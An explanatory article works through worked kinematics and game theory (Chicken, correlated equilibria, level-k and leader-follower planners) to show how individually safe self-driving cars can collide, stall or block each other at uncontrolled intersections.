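# Self-driving cars at intersections: how cars that are each safe alone can endanger one another by anticipating what the others will do

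## How a self-driving car decides to cross, and how two cars can mislead each other

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake, based on data from cameras, radar and other sensors. Such cars are now an ordinary part of traffic in a few American cities. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026. With that many trips on the same streets, two driverless cars will sometimes reach the same intersection at the same time.

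Where two roads cross, the paths of two cars can overlap in a patch of road called the conflict zone, which the cars must not occupy at the same time. Traffic lights keep them apart by giving each road its turn. An uncontrolled intersection has no working signal or sign to set the order, so drivers follow right-of-way rules, which give one road user priority over another. Under section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, for example, a driver approaching an intersection yields to any vehicle that has already entered it from another road. If two vehicles enter at the same time, the one on the left yields to the one on its right.

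These rules leave a good deal to judgement. They don't define "at the same time" in seconds, and two drivers (or two sets of sensors) can differ by a few tenths of a second in their timing and so disagree about who arrived first. Drivers also gain by arriving sooner, since the car already in the intersection has priority. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* also warns drivers never to assume that others will yield to them.

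A driver without priority looks for a gap, the time between one crossing vehicle and the next, and crosses if the gap seems long enough. Automated cars do much the same. In *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields*, Costa, Cerrito and colleagues (2026) simulated a car turning left through traffic on a main road. The car slowed from 10 m/s to a stop and set off 60 seconds into the run, when its forecast showed a large enough gap.

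### The predict-and-plan cycle

The software behind such a decision repeats a short cycle, typically several times a second. It locates the car on a map, detects the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it, and predicts where each will be over the next several seconds. The planner uses those predictions to choose a trajectory, meaning a path and the speed along it. A separate safety layer checks that trajectory and overrides the planner, usually by braking, when the car is about to break a safety rule. The car drives the first fraction of a second of the result, and then the cycle starts again with new sensor data.

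*Intersection* describes how Autoware, an open-source driving system that companies and researchers build on, decides whether to cross. Its intersection module first predicts when its own car will be in the intersection and adds a time margin to both ends of that interval. For each sufficiently likely predicted path of another vehicle, it then checks whether the areas the two vehicles sweep through during the widened interval overlap. If they do, the module places a stop line across the car's path. A decision to stop takes effect at once, but a decision to go must hold for a set period before the car moves, which keeps the module from switching rapidly between the two. Once only sharp braking would stop the car short of the crossing lanes, the module no longer checks for collisions.

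A safety layer follows the planner. Autoware's *Planning component design* keeps validation independent of the planning modules, so that a minimum level of safety remains when a developer replaces the planner, and puts automatic emergency braking last. Autoware's *Intersection Collision Checker* describes one of the validator's checks, which applies when the car is turning. The check estimates other vehicles' speeds directly from raw distance measurements and compares their arrival times with the car's own. By default, it triggers a stop when the arrival times stay less than 1.0 second apart for half a second.

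Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar sequence in a commercial fleet. One part of a large model combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, another predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate onboard layer checks those trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer a "hard backstop".

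Other companies combine these steps more closely. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such a network may not contain a forecast that an engineer could read. But it still has to respond to where other cars are going, and training it on traffic in which people usually yield would probably leave it with an implicit expectation that others will yield.

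Forecasts also vary a lot in quality. Costa and colleagues use about the simplest kind, which assumes that every relevant vehicle will keep its current speed. The next planning step, five seconds later in their simulation, corrects the error. Models at the other end of the range forecast several road users jointly, so that one car's predicted motion depends on another's. Vanhoucke's talk on Waymo's methods, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, presents this approach under the heading "Driving as a Conversation" and contrasts it with forecasting each vehicle separately.

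### Locally safe, and what that leaves open

A plan that passes all of these checks is locally safe, meaning that it is judged safe for one car, given that car's assumptions about how others will behave. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, observe that designers of a single vehicle's strategy tend not to state their assumptions about how other vehicles behave, which prevents any complete guarantee of safety. They prefer to treat safety as a property of the whole group of vehicles. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) similarly notes that driving inherently involves many agents, even though the focus is often on the one car the designer controls.

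Making each car safe on its own is still valuable. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that over more than 220 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. But most of the traffic around those cars was presumably driven by humans, and a total over all crashes reveals little about the rarer case in which two self-driving cars are each predicting what the other will do.

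That case is mutual anticipation, in which every car acts on predictions of what the others will do. Even a car edging forward can make it go wrong. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) lists creeping and hesitation among the implicit signals that an automated car has to interpret at a crossing without lights. But Autoware can make a car creep to see past a building or a truck that blocks its view. A planner that treats creeping as a sign of intent could mistake a car trying to see for one trying to go first.

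### Two cars, 60 metres out

The same kind of misreading can happen even with perfect visibility and no ambiguous signals. For example, two identical cars approach a right-angle crossing, both going straight on. Each is 4.5 m long and travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 60 m from a conflict zone that is 4 m long. Each predicts that the other will hold its speed and reach the zone in 60 ÷ 10 = 6.0 seconds.

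If both held their speed they would collide, so each planner has to change something. Suppose it tries going early, with an acceleration of 1.5 m/s². In *t* seconds the car then covers 10*t* + 0.75*t*² metres. To clear the zone its rear bumper has to pass the far edge, which means that its front bumper has to travel 60 + 4 + 4.5 = 68.5 m:

10*t* + 0.75*t*² = 68.5

*t* = (−10 + √(100 + 3 × 68.5)) ÷ 1.5 = (−10 + 17.48) ÷ 1.5 = 4.99 s

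The planner forecasts that the other car will arrive at 6.0 s. That leaves about one second to spare, so the plan is safe according to the forecast.

The other planner has the same numbers and arrives at the same plan. Each front bumper now reaches the zone after 60 m of accelerating:

10*t* + 0.75*t*² = 60

*t* = (−10 + √280) ÷ 1.5 = 4.49 s

Speed at that moment = 10 + 1.5 × 4.49 = 16.7 m/s

If neither changes its plan, both cars enter after 4.49 seconds at 60 km/h, and each needs the zone for the same half second.

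The cars can also conflict if both planners choose to go second. Each planner forecasts that the other car will leave the zone at 6.85 s, so it could slow gently, at 0.6 m/s², and pass behind, arriving one second later at 7.85 s. If both do this, they arrive at the same time and it is still unclear which should go first, though their much lower speed of 5.3 m/s leaves more room to brake than if both had gone early.

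| What both cars do | Enter the zone | Leave the zone | Speed on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed (what each predicts of the other) | 6.00 s | 6.85 s | 10.0 m/s |
| Accelerate at 1.5 m/s² | 4.49 s | 4.99 s | 16.7 m/s |
| Slow at 0.6 m/s² | 7.85 s | 9.63 s | 5.3 m/s |

*Times if both cars keep to the same plan and nothing stops them.*

A safety layer that uses the same forecast would not flag the plan when it is made. The two predicted arrival times differ by 6.0 − 4.49 = 1.51 seconds, more than the 1.0 second at which Autoware's checker would trigger by default. (That checker covers turns, so this only compares margins and doesn't test Autoware.) One second later, each car can measure the other's speed as 11.5 m/s, and a new constant-speed forecast puts the other's arrival at about 5.3 s, which is earlier than first predicted but still later than the true time. What happens next depends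 on how the two cars react to each other as they replan.

California's rule that the car on the left yields in a tie doesn't settle who goes first, because neither planner forecasts a tie. Each forecasts that its own car will enter the intersection a second and a half before the other, and a car already in the intersection has priority.

The example depends on a car being free to accelerate that hard. Costa and colleagues cap acceleration at 0.9 m/s² and speed at 12.5 m/s. Under those caps, the car would clear the zone in about 5.76 seconds, a quarter of a second before the other car is predicted to arrive. A planner that requires a one-second gap would not try it. Speed limits and gentle driving therefore prevent some of these collisions, but they don't help when both cars slow down.

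### Three expectations that can make a car speed up

Speeding up at a crossing is not a fault in itself. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) simulates eight cars at a crossing without signals. In the version with a major and a minor road, minor-road cars in or near the conflict area exceed their target speed to clear it while others wait. This works because the cars' choices are compatible. Problems arise when a car accelerates because of an expectation that turns out to be false, and at least three different expectations can produce the same acceleration.

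In the worked example, the predictor wrongly predicts that the other car will hold its speed, because it treats that car as a moving object with no plans of its own. A predictor that allowed for the other car's response might avoid this error, provided that its model of the other car's planner was right.

**The others will give way.** Here the car wrongly expects the others to react by yielding. The expectation may come from a rule. Autoware's maps carry right-of-way tags, and its intersection module excludes from its search the lanes over which its own car has priority. There is a case for this, since a car that braked for everyone who ought to yield would cross very slowly. The planner by Costa and colleagues is more cautious and keeps monitoring a vehicle that should yield until it has nearly stopped. If two cars each expect the other to yield, the cause is a disagreement about priority,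 or perhaps both cars' experience of other drivers backing down. Better motion forecasting would not necessarily fix either problem.

**The others will accelerate too.** Suppose a car in the example correctly predicts that the other will accelerate at 1.5 m/s² and enter after 4.49 s. If it accelerates at the same rate, its own forecast implies a crash. To get clear just before the other enters, it would need to accelerate at 2.3 m/s². To get clear a full second before, it would need about 5.5 m/s², which few passengers would tolerate. Taken alone, the forecast is a reason to wait. A planner that speeds up anyway needs another reason, such as a belief that the other car will back down at the last moment or the fact that its own car can no longer stop. Whether that reason is a good one depends on payoffs and best replies.

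A recording of two cars accelerating towards the same patch of road would not show which of the three expectations had caused this. An engineer might guess wrong and improve the predictor when the fault was in the priority rule.

### Miscoordination and its three outcomes

The cars in the example suffer from miscoordination, a bad joint outcome that arises when agents who all want to avoid it make choices that do not fit together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more strictly, for agents that share a goal and still fail to reach it. It treats two autonomous vehicles on one road as close enough to that case, because a collision would harm both far more than either could gain by getting slightly ahead. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) instead classifies intersections as competitive problems, since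 every vehicle tries to go as soon as possible. Both descriptions are fair, and the broader definition covers cars that share an interest in avoiding a crash but compete over who goes first.

Hammond and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they trained one language model on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left, then put both in the same simulated scenes. The pair failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were older chatbots that chose actions from descriptions of a scene, so the failure rate can't be applied to real cars. The mechanism does apply, because a habit that works well among drivers who share it can fail when they meet drivers with a different one.

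Miscoordination at a crossing can end in three ways. Mariani and colleagues use two terms that help sort them. Safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens.

A **collision** is the failure of safety, with two cars in the conflict zone at once.

A **standoff** is a failure of liveness in which two or more cars wait for or block one another and none proceeds. Rules can cause standoffs as well as prevent them. If four cars arrive together, one on each approach, each has another on its right, so all four wait if they strictly follow the yield-to-the-right rule. Forecasts can also prolong a standoff. Under a constant-speed forecast, a stationary car stays stationary, so two waiting cars may both find the way clear, start together and then stop together.

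The remaining outcome is **one stream blocking another**. Traffic moves on only one road, because its cars follow one another too closely to leave a gap that a car on the other road would accept. Every driver in the moving stream may be behaving reasonably and within the rules. Cars can also block the other road by entering the junction when their exit is full and stopping across the other road's path. Autoware checks for this and holds the car back if vehicles are standing just beyond the intersection. Unlike a crash, blocking is a matter of degree. The simulated car that stopped and waited for a gap before its left turn was delayed, and Mariani and colleagues would call it starvation if the gap had never come.

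## What game theory says about expecting others to go

Whether a car should speed up because it expects another to do the same depends on the losses from each combination of choices. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, set out such losses in a table. Suppose cars A and B approach the same conflict zone and each either goes or waits. A car that goes alone loses nothing, and a car that waits while the other goes loses 3 seconds. If both wait, each loses 5 seconds, because they must still settle who goes first. A collision counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds for each car, which is far too low for a real crash but keeps the arithmetic simple.

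| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0 and 3 |
| A waits | 3 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

*Cost to A, then cost to B. Lower is better.*

This is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants to go first but both going is the worst outcome for both. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who swerves in that contest would prefer the other to swerve too. At a crossing, however, the car that gives way does better if the other car takes its turn, as in the table above. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, describes a crossroads where both drivers are worse off if both slow down, because they arrive with priority still unsettled. Some theorists call this variant a "leader" game.

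A player's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the other to do. If car B goes, car A loses 1,000 by going and 3 by waiting, so A should wait. If B waits, A loses nothing by going and 5 by waiting, so A should go. Expecting the other car to go is therefore a reason to wait.

The same holds when A is unsure. Let *p* be the probability that B goes:

Expected cost to A of going = 1,000*p*

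Expected cost to A of waiting = 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p*

Going has a lower expected loss than waiting only when *p* is below 5/1,002, or about 0.5%. A should go only if it is more than about 99.5% sure that B will wait, and any evidence that B is accelerating weakens the case for going. The two cars that sped up from 60 metres out followed this rule, but their forecasts were wrong. Each made the best reply to a forecast that the other would arrive after it had left the conflict zone, and so would go second.

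### When going is the best reply to going

Some situations near a junction have a different payoff table, and the simplest is when a car is too close to stop in time. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) calculates a vehicle's stopping distance as the distance it covers during its reaction time plus its braking distance. A car travelling at 10 m/s that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m to stop. If it is only 8 m from a 4 m conflict zone when it decides to brake, its front bumper stops 5.3 m past the near edge. A car 4.5 m long would then cover almost the whole zone.

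The same car would be clear in 1.65 seconds if it held its speed and in 1.48 seconds if it accelerated at 1.5 m/s². Most of the benefit comes from not braking, and accelerating saves about another sixth of a second. Drivers face a similar choice when a light turns yellow. In a teaching game from Virginia Tech, the player chooses when to end a green light, and the approaching cars then either speed up to cross or stop.

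A car in this position should keep going whether the other car goes or waits, so its reason for going doesn't depend on its forecast of the other car. The forecast may still affect how hard it should accelerate.

A car following close behind makes waiting riskier, but going is still the better reply only when it is likely to succeed. Suppose a crash from behind counts as a loss of 300, compared with 1,000 for a crash into a car's side. Even if braking made a crash from behind certain, the expected loss from waiting would be 303, so going would be better only if the car had roughly a 70% chance or more of getting clear in time. If braking brought a 10% chance of a crash from behind, the expected loss from waiting would be 33, and going would need about a 97% chance of success. A close follower is usually a reason to brake earlier and more gently.

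Joining a moving stream is the case in which expecting others to speed up does justify speeding up. The joining car has to fit into a gap between two vehicles. The vehicle behind may hit it if it joins a fast stream slowly, and it may hit the vehicle in front if it joins a slow stream fast. For simplicity, the table treats the drivers in the stream as one player.

| | Stream moves fast | Stream moves slowly |
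|---|---|---|
| Car joins fast | 0 and 0 | 200 and 200 |
| Car joins slowly | 200 and 200 | 2 and 2 |

*Cost to the joining car, then cost to the stream.*

The best reply is now to match the other side's speed, whether fast or slow. The joining car should speed up if it thinks the probability that the stream will move fast is above 198/398, or just under 50%. If its forecast rises from 10% to 90%, it should therefore switch from slow to fast, whereas in Chicken the same rise only strengthens the case for waiting.

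Accelerating isn't always the better choice at a merge, however. Lin and Tian give a sample table in which a car on the main road can yield or accelerate while another car merges early or late. Yielding gives the main-road car a score of 2 instead of 1 in one case and 5 instead of 3 in the other, so it should yield whatever the merging car does. The merging car may have less choice, because its lane is about to end.

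A planner therefore has to recognise which game it is in as well as predict what the other car will do. When a nearby car accelerates, the planner has reason to speed up on a slip road but slow down at a crossing. An end-to-end network trained mainly on motorway driving could plausibly speed up at the crossing too.

### Leaving it to chance

In an equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. Chicken has two equilibria without randomness: A goes and B waits, or B goes and A waits. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each car chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Going and waiting must then be equally good for each car on average, since otherwise it would always pick the better one. This happens when each car goes with probability 5/1,002, as calculated earlier.

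| Outcome | Probability | Per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | (5/1,002)² | 25 |
| One goes, one waits | 2 × (5/1,002) × (997/1,002) | 9,930 |
| Both wait | (997/1,002)² | 990,045 |

The cars rarely collide, but they both wait about 99% of the time. Each loses 4.99 on average, which is more than the 3 it would lose by always giving way to a car that always goes. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* presents a biased coin as the best solution at an intersection without lights. With these losses, both cars would do better by agreeing in advance that one of them will always give way.

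Other reasonable payoffs give similar results. Roth (2017), in *Correlated Equilibria*, assigns a payoff of 1 to going alone, 0 to stopping and −100 to a crash. Each driver then stops with probability 100/101, so both enter the intersection in about 98 of every million encounters. Their average payoff is zero, the same as if they always stopped.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) treats the probabilities as each player's uncertainty about what the others will do. They can therefore apply to self-driving cars, even though few engineers would let a car choose at random. A's planner may follow fixed rules, but B cannot see A's sensor readings or settings, so B is uncertain what A will do.

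On that reading, the 25-per-million figure depends on two assumptions that self-driving cars might not meet. One is that the two cars choose independently. Cars that run the same software and respond to the same cue, such as a shadow or a gap in the traffic, could tend to go at the same time. If they always made the same choice, both would go in 4,990 encounters per million, 200 times as many.

The mixed equilibrium also assumes that each car's estimate of the other is right. Aumann assumes that people's estimates differ only because they have different information. Predictors that two companies trained separately could differ for other reasons, including error. If each car estimates a 0.1% chance that the other will go, below the 0.5% threshold, both go every time, so the mixed equilibrium doesn't limit how often cars collide when their estimates are wrong.

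### Why identical cars have trouble choosing

In both good equilibria, one car goes and the other waits. Two cars with the same software in mirror-image positions receive the same inputs, so a fixed rule makes them both go or both wait. More computing power won't help, because any reasoning that leads car A to go also leads car B to go.

Soni and Fox (2026) point out in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that if two road users knew each other's positions and speeds exactly, one would always be slightly closer and should go first. The difficulty is that their perception is uncertain. At 10 m/s, a car that is 30 cm closer arrives 0.03 seconds sooner. If each car's measurement of the difference can be wrong by half a metre, both may conclude that they are ahead, or both may conclude that they are behind.

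Playing an equilibrium strategy does not protect a car from this. Hammond and colleagues explain that in a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Designers can therefore build a strong chess program without knowing whom it will face. There is no such guarantee at a crossing, which has two good equilibria, each with a different car going while the other waits. If each car follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, both will go at once.

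### Signals, conventions and focal points

The cars need some difference that both can see and both treat the same way. A traffic light creates one. Suppose it shows green to A and red to B half the time, and the reverse otherwise. A car that sees green knows the other sees red. If the other follows the light, the car that sees green loses nothing by going and 5 by waiting. Likewise, a car that sees red loses 3 by waiting and 1,000 by going. Each car therefore does best by following the light if the other does, even without police or fines.

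Aumann called this arrangement a correlated equilibrium. The players' choices depend on linked signals, and no player has a reason to depart from the plan after seeing its own signal. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe a traffic light in *Correlated Equilibrium* as a fair randomising device that avoids the bad outcome entirely. In the crossing table, the light cuts the average cost per car from 4.99 to 1.5. The total cost is 3, the same as when A always goes first, but the light shares the waiting equally.

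The signal has to be reliable. In an example from Utrecht University, the lights are faulty, so a driver who sees green can't be certain that the crossing traffic sees red. By the threshold from the first table, a car should wait even at a green light if more than about 1 in 200 of its greens coincide with a green for the other side. Errors that show red to both sides are less harmful, since they cause delay and a car at a red light still has good reason to wait.

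A convention can also coordinate drivers without any equipment. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as regularities that people follow because they expect others to follow them, though a different regularity would have worked if everyone had expected that one instead. Driving on the right is the standard example. Giving way to the car on the right is another. Being on the right doesn't make a car more deserving of priority, but two drivers on crossing roads can usually both see which car is on the right.

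Lewis's account fits the crossing better than it fits the contest between two drivers. It requires outcomes in which no participant would want any one of them to act differently. When A goes and B waits, B loses 3, but it would lose 5 if A also waited. B therefore benefits when A takes its turn, so both cars have a reason to keep the convention. In the contest, the driver who swerves would much prefer that the other swerve too.

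But a convention only helps cars that agree on when it applies, and the cars that sped up from 60 metres out did not expect a tie. The car with priority must also be able to rely on others to yield. If the collision cost is 1,000, it should go on priority alone only if fewer than about 1 in 200 others fail to yield. If the cost is 1,000,000, that threshold drops to about 1 in 200,000. A very cautious car would need to see the other one slowing before it used its priority, and the other might be waiting to see it go.

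Without a signal or agreed rule, people often settle on whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose noon at Grand Central Terminal. At a crossing, the car on the wider road or the one that seems to have arrived first may stand out as the one to go.

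What stands out depends on experience, though, so two planners trained in different cities might pick out different features. Engineers can avoid this by writing the same feature into both planners, but that creates a convention, which every company would again need to adopt.

### Chicken played one step at a time

The tables so far allow each car only one decision, but real cars keep adjusting as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the approach as repeated rounds of Chicken. The model is meant for an automated vehicle that meets either another vehicle at an intersection without signs or a pedestrian crossing the road.

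Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) had people play the model as a board game. Their paper, *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, sets out the rules. Two players move along the arms of a plus-shaped grid. On every turn, they choose simultaneously whether to advance one square or two. They cannot steer, and they communicate only through their visible positions. Each loses a fixed amount for every turn it takes to arrive and a much larger amount in a collision. In the basic version, both players face the same penalties, and both know this.

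Fox and colleagues solve the game backwards. Write *v*(*y*, *x*) for what the players can expect when one is *y* squares from the crossing and the other is *x* squares away. Each turn is then a small game with four possible results:

| | Other moves 1 | Other moves 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 1 | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| Moves 2 | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

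The values close to the crossing are known, because there the players have either passed or collided. Working backward from those values fills in the rest of the table, square by square, to the start. If one player slows on a turn when the other doesn't, this breaks the tie and the faster player passes first.

Fox and colleagues concluded that when position is the only signal, both players' best strategies must include some probability of allowing a collision. If one player were certain to yield, the other could always go, so a player who wants to make progress must credibly threaten not to yield.

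The model also contains a risk unrelated to threats. Soni and Fox count a collision when both players are within one square of the crossing point. Consider two identical players who care only about avoiding a crash, are equally far from the crossing point and choose independently. At two squares away, they will collide whatever they do. At three squares away, they collide only if they make the same choice, so their best strategy is for each to toss a coin, which leaves a collision probability of 1/2.

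Four squares out, moving fast together leads to a certain collision, and moving slowly together takes them to the three-square position. The lowest risk comes from each moving fast with probability 1/3:

(1/3)² × 1 + (2/3)² × 1/2 = 1/3

From five, six and seven squares, the lowest risks are 1/5, 1/8 and 1/13. Each denominator is the sum of the previous two. From ten squares, where the board-game players started, the lowest risk is 1/55, or about 1.8%, and from twenty it is 1 in 6,765. A larger penalty for crashing cannot reduce these risks, because the players already care only about avoiding a crash. To lower the risk, they need more turns or some way of telling themselves apart.

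Much of this risk arises because the game's rules don't let players stop. Soni and Fox explain that players can slow down but not halt, which ensures that every game ends. Two players who keep yielding to each other therefore still collide. Camara, Romano and colleagues similarly say that in real traffic, two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones, because they keep getting closer without deciding who goes first. Cars that can stop in time can avoid a collision even if both keep yielding, but they may end up in a standoff.

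In the model, some collision risk must remain because the players are equal, can signal only through their position, and cannot brake to a halt. If both trusted a rule based on who is on the right, the risk in the model would fall to zero.

The model also needs a way to choose among several equilibria. *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020) explains that standard game theory doesn't tell players which one to use. This matters little to a researcher describing traffic flow, but a car has to act. The 2018 method removes equilibria that favour one player over the other where it can, and mixes the remaining strategies in equal parts. It then repeatedly adjusts each player's strategy to the other's past choices until both strategies settle. Its designers argue that two rational players should reach the same answer without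 communicating.

That argument is open to doubt. Both cars have to use the same method, so the method is itself a kind of convention. The method also rules out the equilibria in which one car goes first, which are the ones without collisions. Ruling them out makes sense only if the cars cannot see any difference that could decide which goes first.

When the two sides have unequal payoffs, the choice of method affects which side tends to yield. Camara and Fox report that the more vulnerable side yields more often in the sequential model. The mixed equilibrium of the one-shot table gives the opposite result, because the probability that A goes depends on B's payoffs. If a collision becomes ten times as bad for B alone, A goes about a tenth as often and B goes as often as before. Few people would expect a lorry to go less often against a cyclist than against another lorry, which is a reason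 to be wary of mixed equilibria as predictions of real behaviour.

### Would cars that value safety enough ever both go?

One could object that these results depend on setting the cost of a collision too low. Camara, Romano and colleagues note that in reality a crash usually costs millions of times as much as a second of commuting time. If a collision costs *C* and the other costs stay the same, each car in the one-shot game goes with probability 5/(*C* + 2).

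| Cost of a collision | Each car goes | Both go | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 25 per million | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 25 per trillion | 99.999% |

The objection is largely right about collisions from deliberate risk-taking. At the higher cost, a billion such encounters a year would produce about one collision every 40 years. But the cars would get stuck in standoffs. Even at the lower cost, two cars that repeated the same gamble every five seconds would need about 100 attempts on average, or more than eight minutes, before either one moved. Cars that planned ahead would anticipate the long wait and take larger risks to avoid it.

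Treating a collision as infinitely bad doesn't give a stable answer either. Each car would then go only if the other were certain to wait. But if both always wait, that condition is met, and each has a reason to go. The only equilibria left require the cars to behave differently, and cars with nothing to distinguish them can't reach those.

A more serious weakness in the objection is that a planner multiplies the penalty for a crash by the probability it assigns to one. The cars that sped up from 60 metres out each predicted a second to spare. If their planners put the probability of a collision at zero, the product is zero whether the penalty is a thousand or a trillion. Level-k models can produce the same mistake, because each player chooses the best reply to an opponent it assumes reasons one step less than it does.

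Besides raising the planner's penalty for a crash, engineers can make its forecast less confident. Suppose a planner always allows at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that another car will go. With a collision penalty of 1,000,000, it should go only if that chance is below 1 in 200,000, so it will never go ahead of a car that could still reach the conflict zone. If two such cars meet, they won't both go, because each will wait for the other.

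Other road users may also take advantage of such caution. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* describes a scenario in which city centres are gridlocked because pedestrians have learned that driverless cars always yield. Camara and Fox suggest that vehicles could discourage this with penalties much milder than a collision, such as sounding the horn or coming uncomfortably close. Such penalties would deter another driverless car only if its planner treated a horn or a near miss as something to avoid.

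The same incentives could affect competition between manufacturers. Camara and Fox argue that buying a heavy vehicle such as an SUV can be rational for drivers who value their time, because others yield to it, until everyone else buys one too. A company could similarly program its cars to be slightly more assertive than its rivals'. Its cars would get through junctions faster as long as the rivals' cars gave way, and each rival would have a reason to do the same.

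## Simulations of cars that predict each other's plans

The two cars that sped up from 60 metres out used the simplest forecast, which assumes the other car will hold its speed. More elaborate planners assume the other driver is also planning. Simulation is the easiest way to find out what happens when two such planners meet, but researchers often test one against scripted drivers instead. Predicting how two cars with the same planner would interact then requires working through its rules.

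### Reasoning one step further than the other car

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 driver follows a simple rule and ignores what others may decide. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 driver does the same but assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on.

In the two-car example, suppose a level 0 car holds its speed and reaches the conflict zone after 6.0 seconds. A level 1 car then accelerates at 1.5 m/s² and clears the zone after 4.99 seconds. A level 2 car predicts this and holds its speed, because it will arrive a second after the other car has left. A level 2 car therefore drives exactly like a level 0 car, a level 3 car drives like a level 1 car, and the pattern repeats.

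| | Other car: even level | Other car: odd level |
|---|---|---|
| Even level (holds speed) | Both enter at 6.00 s, at 10.0 m/s | Other car passes first, with 1 s to spare |
| Odd level (accelerates) | This car passes first, with 1 s to spare | Both enter at 4.49 s, at 16.7 m/s |

*Results if neither car changes its plan.*

Safety here depends on whether one car's level is odd and the other's is even, which neither car can control, so reasoning further ahead doesn't make a car safer.

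The level-0 rule determines which levels are dangerous. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, simulated cars at a four-way crossing, a T-junction and a roundabout. Their level-0 car treats every other vehicle as a stationary obstacle, so it drives as if everyone will give way. A level-1 car assumes the others are level-0 and yields to them, while a level-2 car assumes the others are level-1 and will yield, so it goes.

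In their examples with three cars, a mix of level-1 and level-2 cars got through. Three level-1 cars got stuck at the T-junction, each yielding to the others, and level-2 cars collided at all three kinds of junction. The researchers chose the starting positions in these examples to show the failures, but in 2,000 runs with random starting positions, a level-2 car among other level-2 cars still had the lowest success rate of any combination. Success rates fell as the number of cars rose, and were highest at the roundabout. The simulated cars were slow, with a top speed of 5 m/s.

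Other cars can be hard to predict even when a car guesses their level correctly. In the motorway simulations of *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016), other vehicles entered the safety zone of a level-2 car among level-1 cars more often than that of a level-1 car among level-0 cars, although both test cars had the right model of the traffic around them. This is probably because level-1 cars react to their surroundings, which makes them harder to predict.

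Engineers could choose a better level-0 rule if a poor one causes the trouble. Lin's doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Safety-Critical Decision Making and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2026), makes level 0 a cautious trajectory that keeps a safety margin, and higher levels improve on it. In runs with eight cars placed symmetrically around a crossing, Lin's planner had no collisions, and 95–98% of its cars arrived. The comparison methods had collisions in 15–35% of runs.

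The cautious starting point may not account for all of this large improvement. Lin's planner also assigns cars different reasoning levels according to how soon they face a collision, so cars that would otherwise reason identically can reason at different levels. This should work best when every car runs the same method on similar measurements. The argument that higher levels inherit the safety margin also depends on other cars holding their velocity. Lin ran 40 trials of the case in which all eight cars go straight, and a true collision rate of up to about 7% could plausibly produce no collisions in that many trials.

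### Two leaders, or none

In a leader-follower game, one car chooses first, taking into account that the other will see its choice and make its best reply. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues built a planner of this kind in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). It predicts how a human driver would respond to each of its possible plans, then picks the plan with the best combined result. The car can then pull into a gap because it predicts that the driver behind will slow.

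This is useful when the other driver responds that way. But if both cars run the planner, both act as leaders. Car A calculates that if it accelerates, B's best reply is to hold its speed and pass behind. B makes the same calculation about A, and both accelerate.

Traffic rules can instead decide which car is the leader and which is the follower. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) make the car closer to the intersection's entrance the leader. If the cars are equally close, the one on the right leads, and if that doesn't settle it, a car going straight leads one that is turning. The follower plans for the worst the leader might do, and the leader chooses its own actions expecting the follower to be this cautious.

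Two cars can still disagree about which is closer. Suppose car A is closer by 30 cm, and each car's estimate of the difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a metre. Each car then has a 73% chance of correctly judging which is closer.

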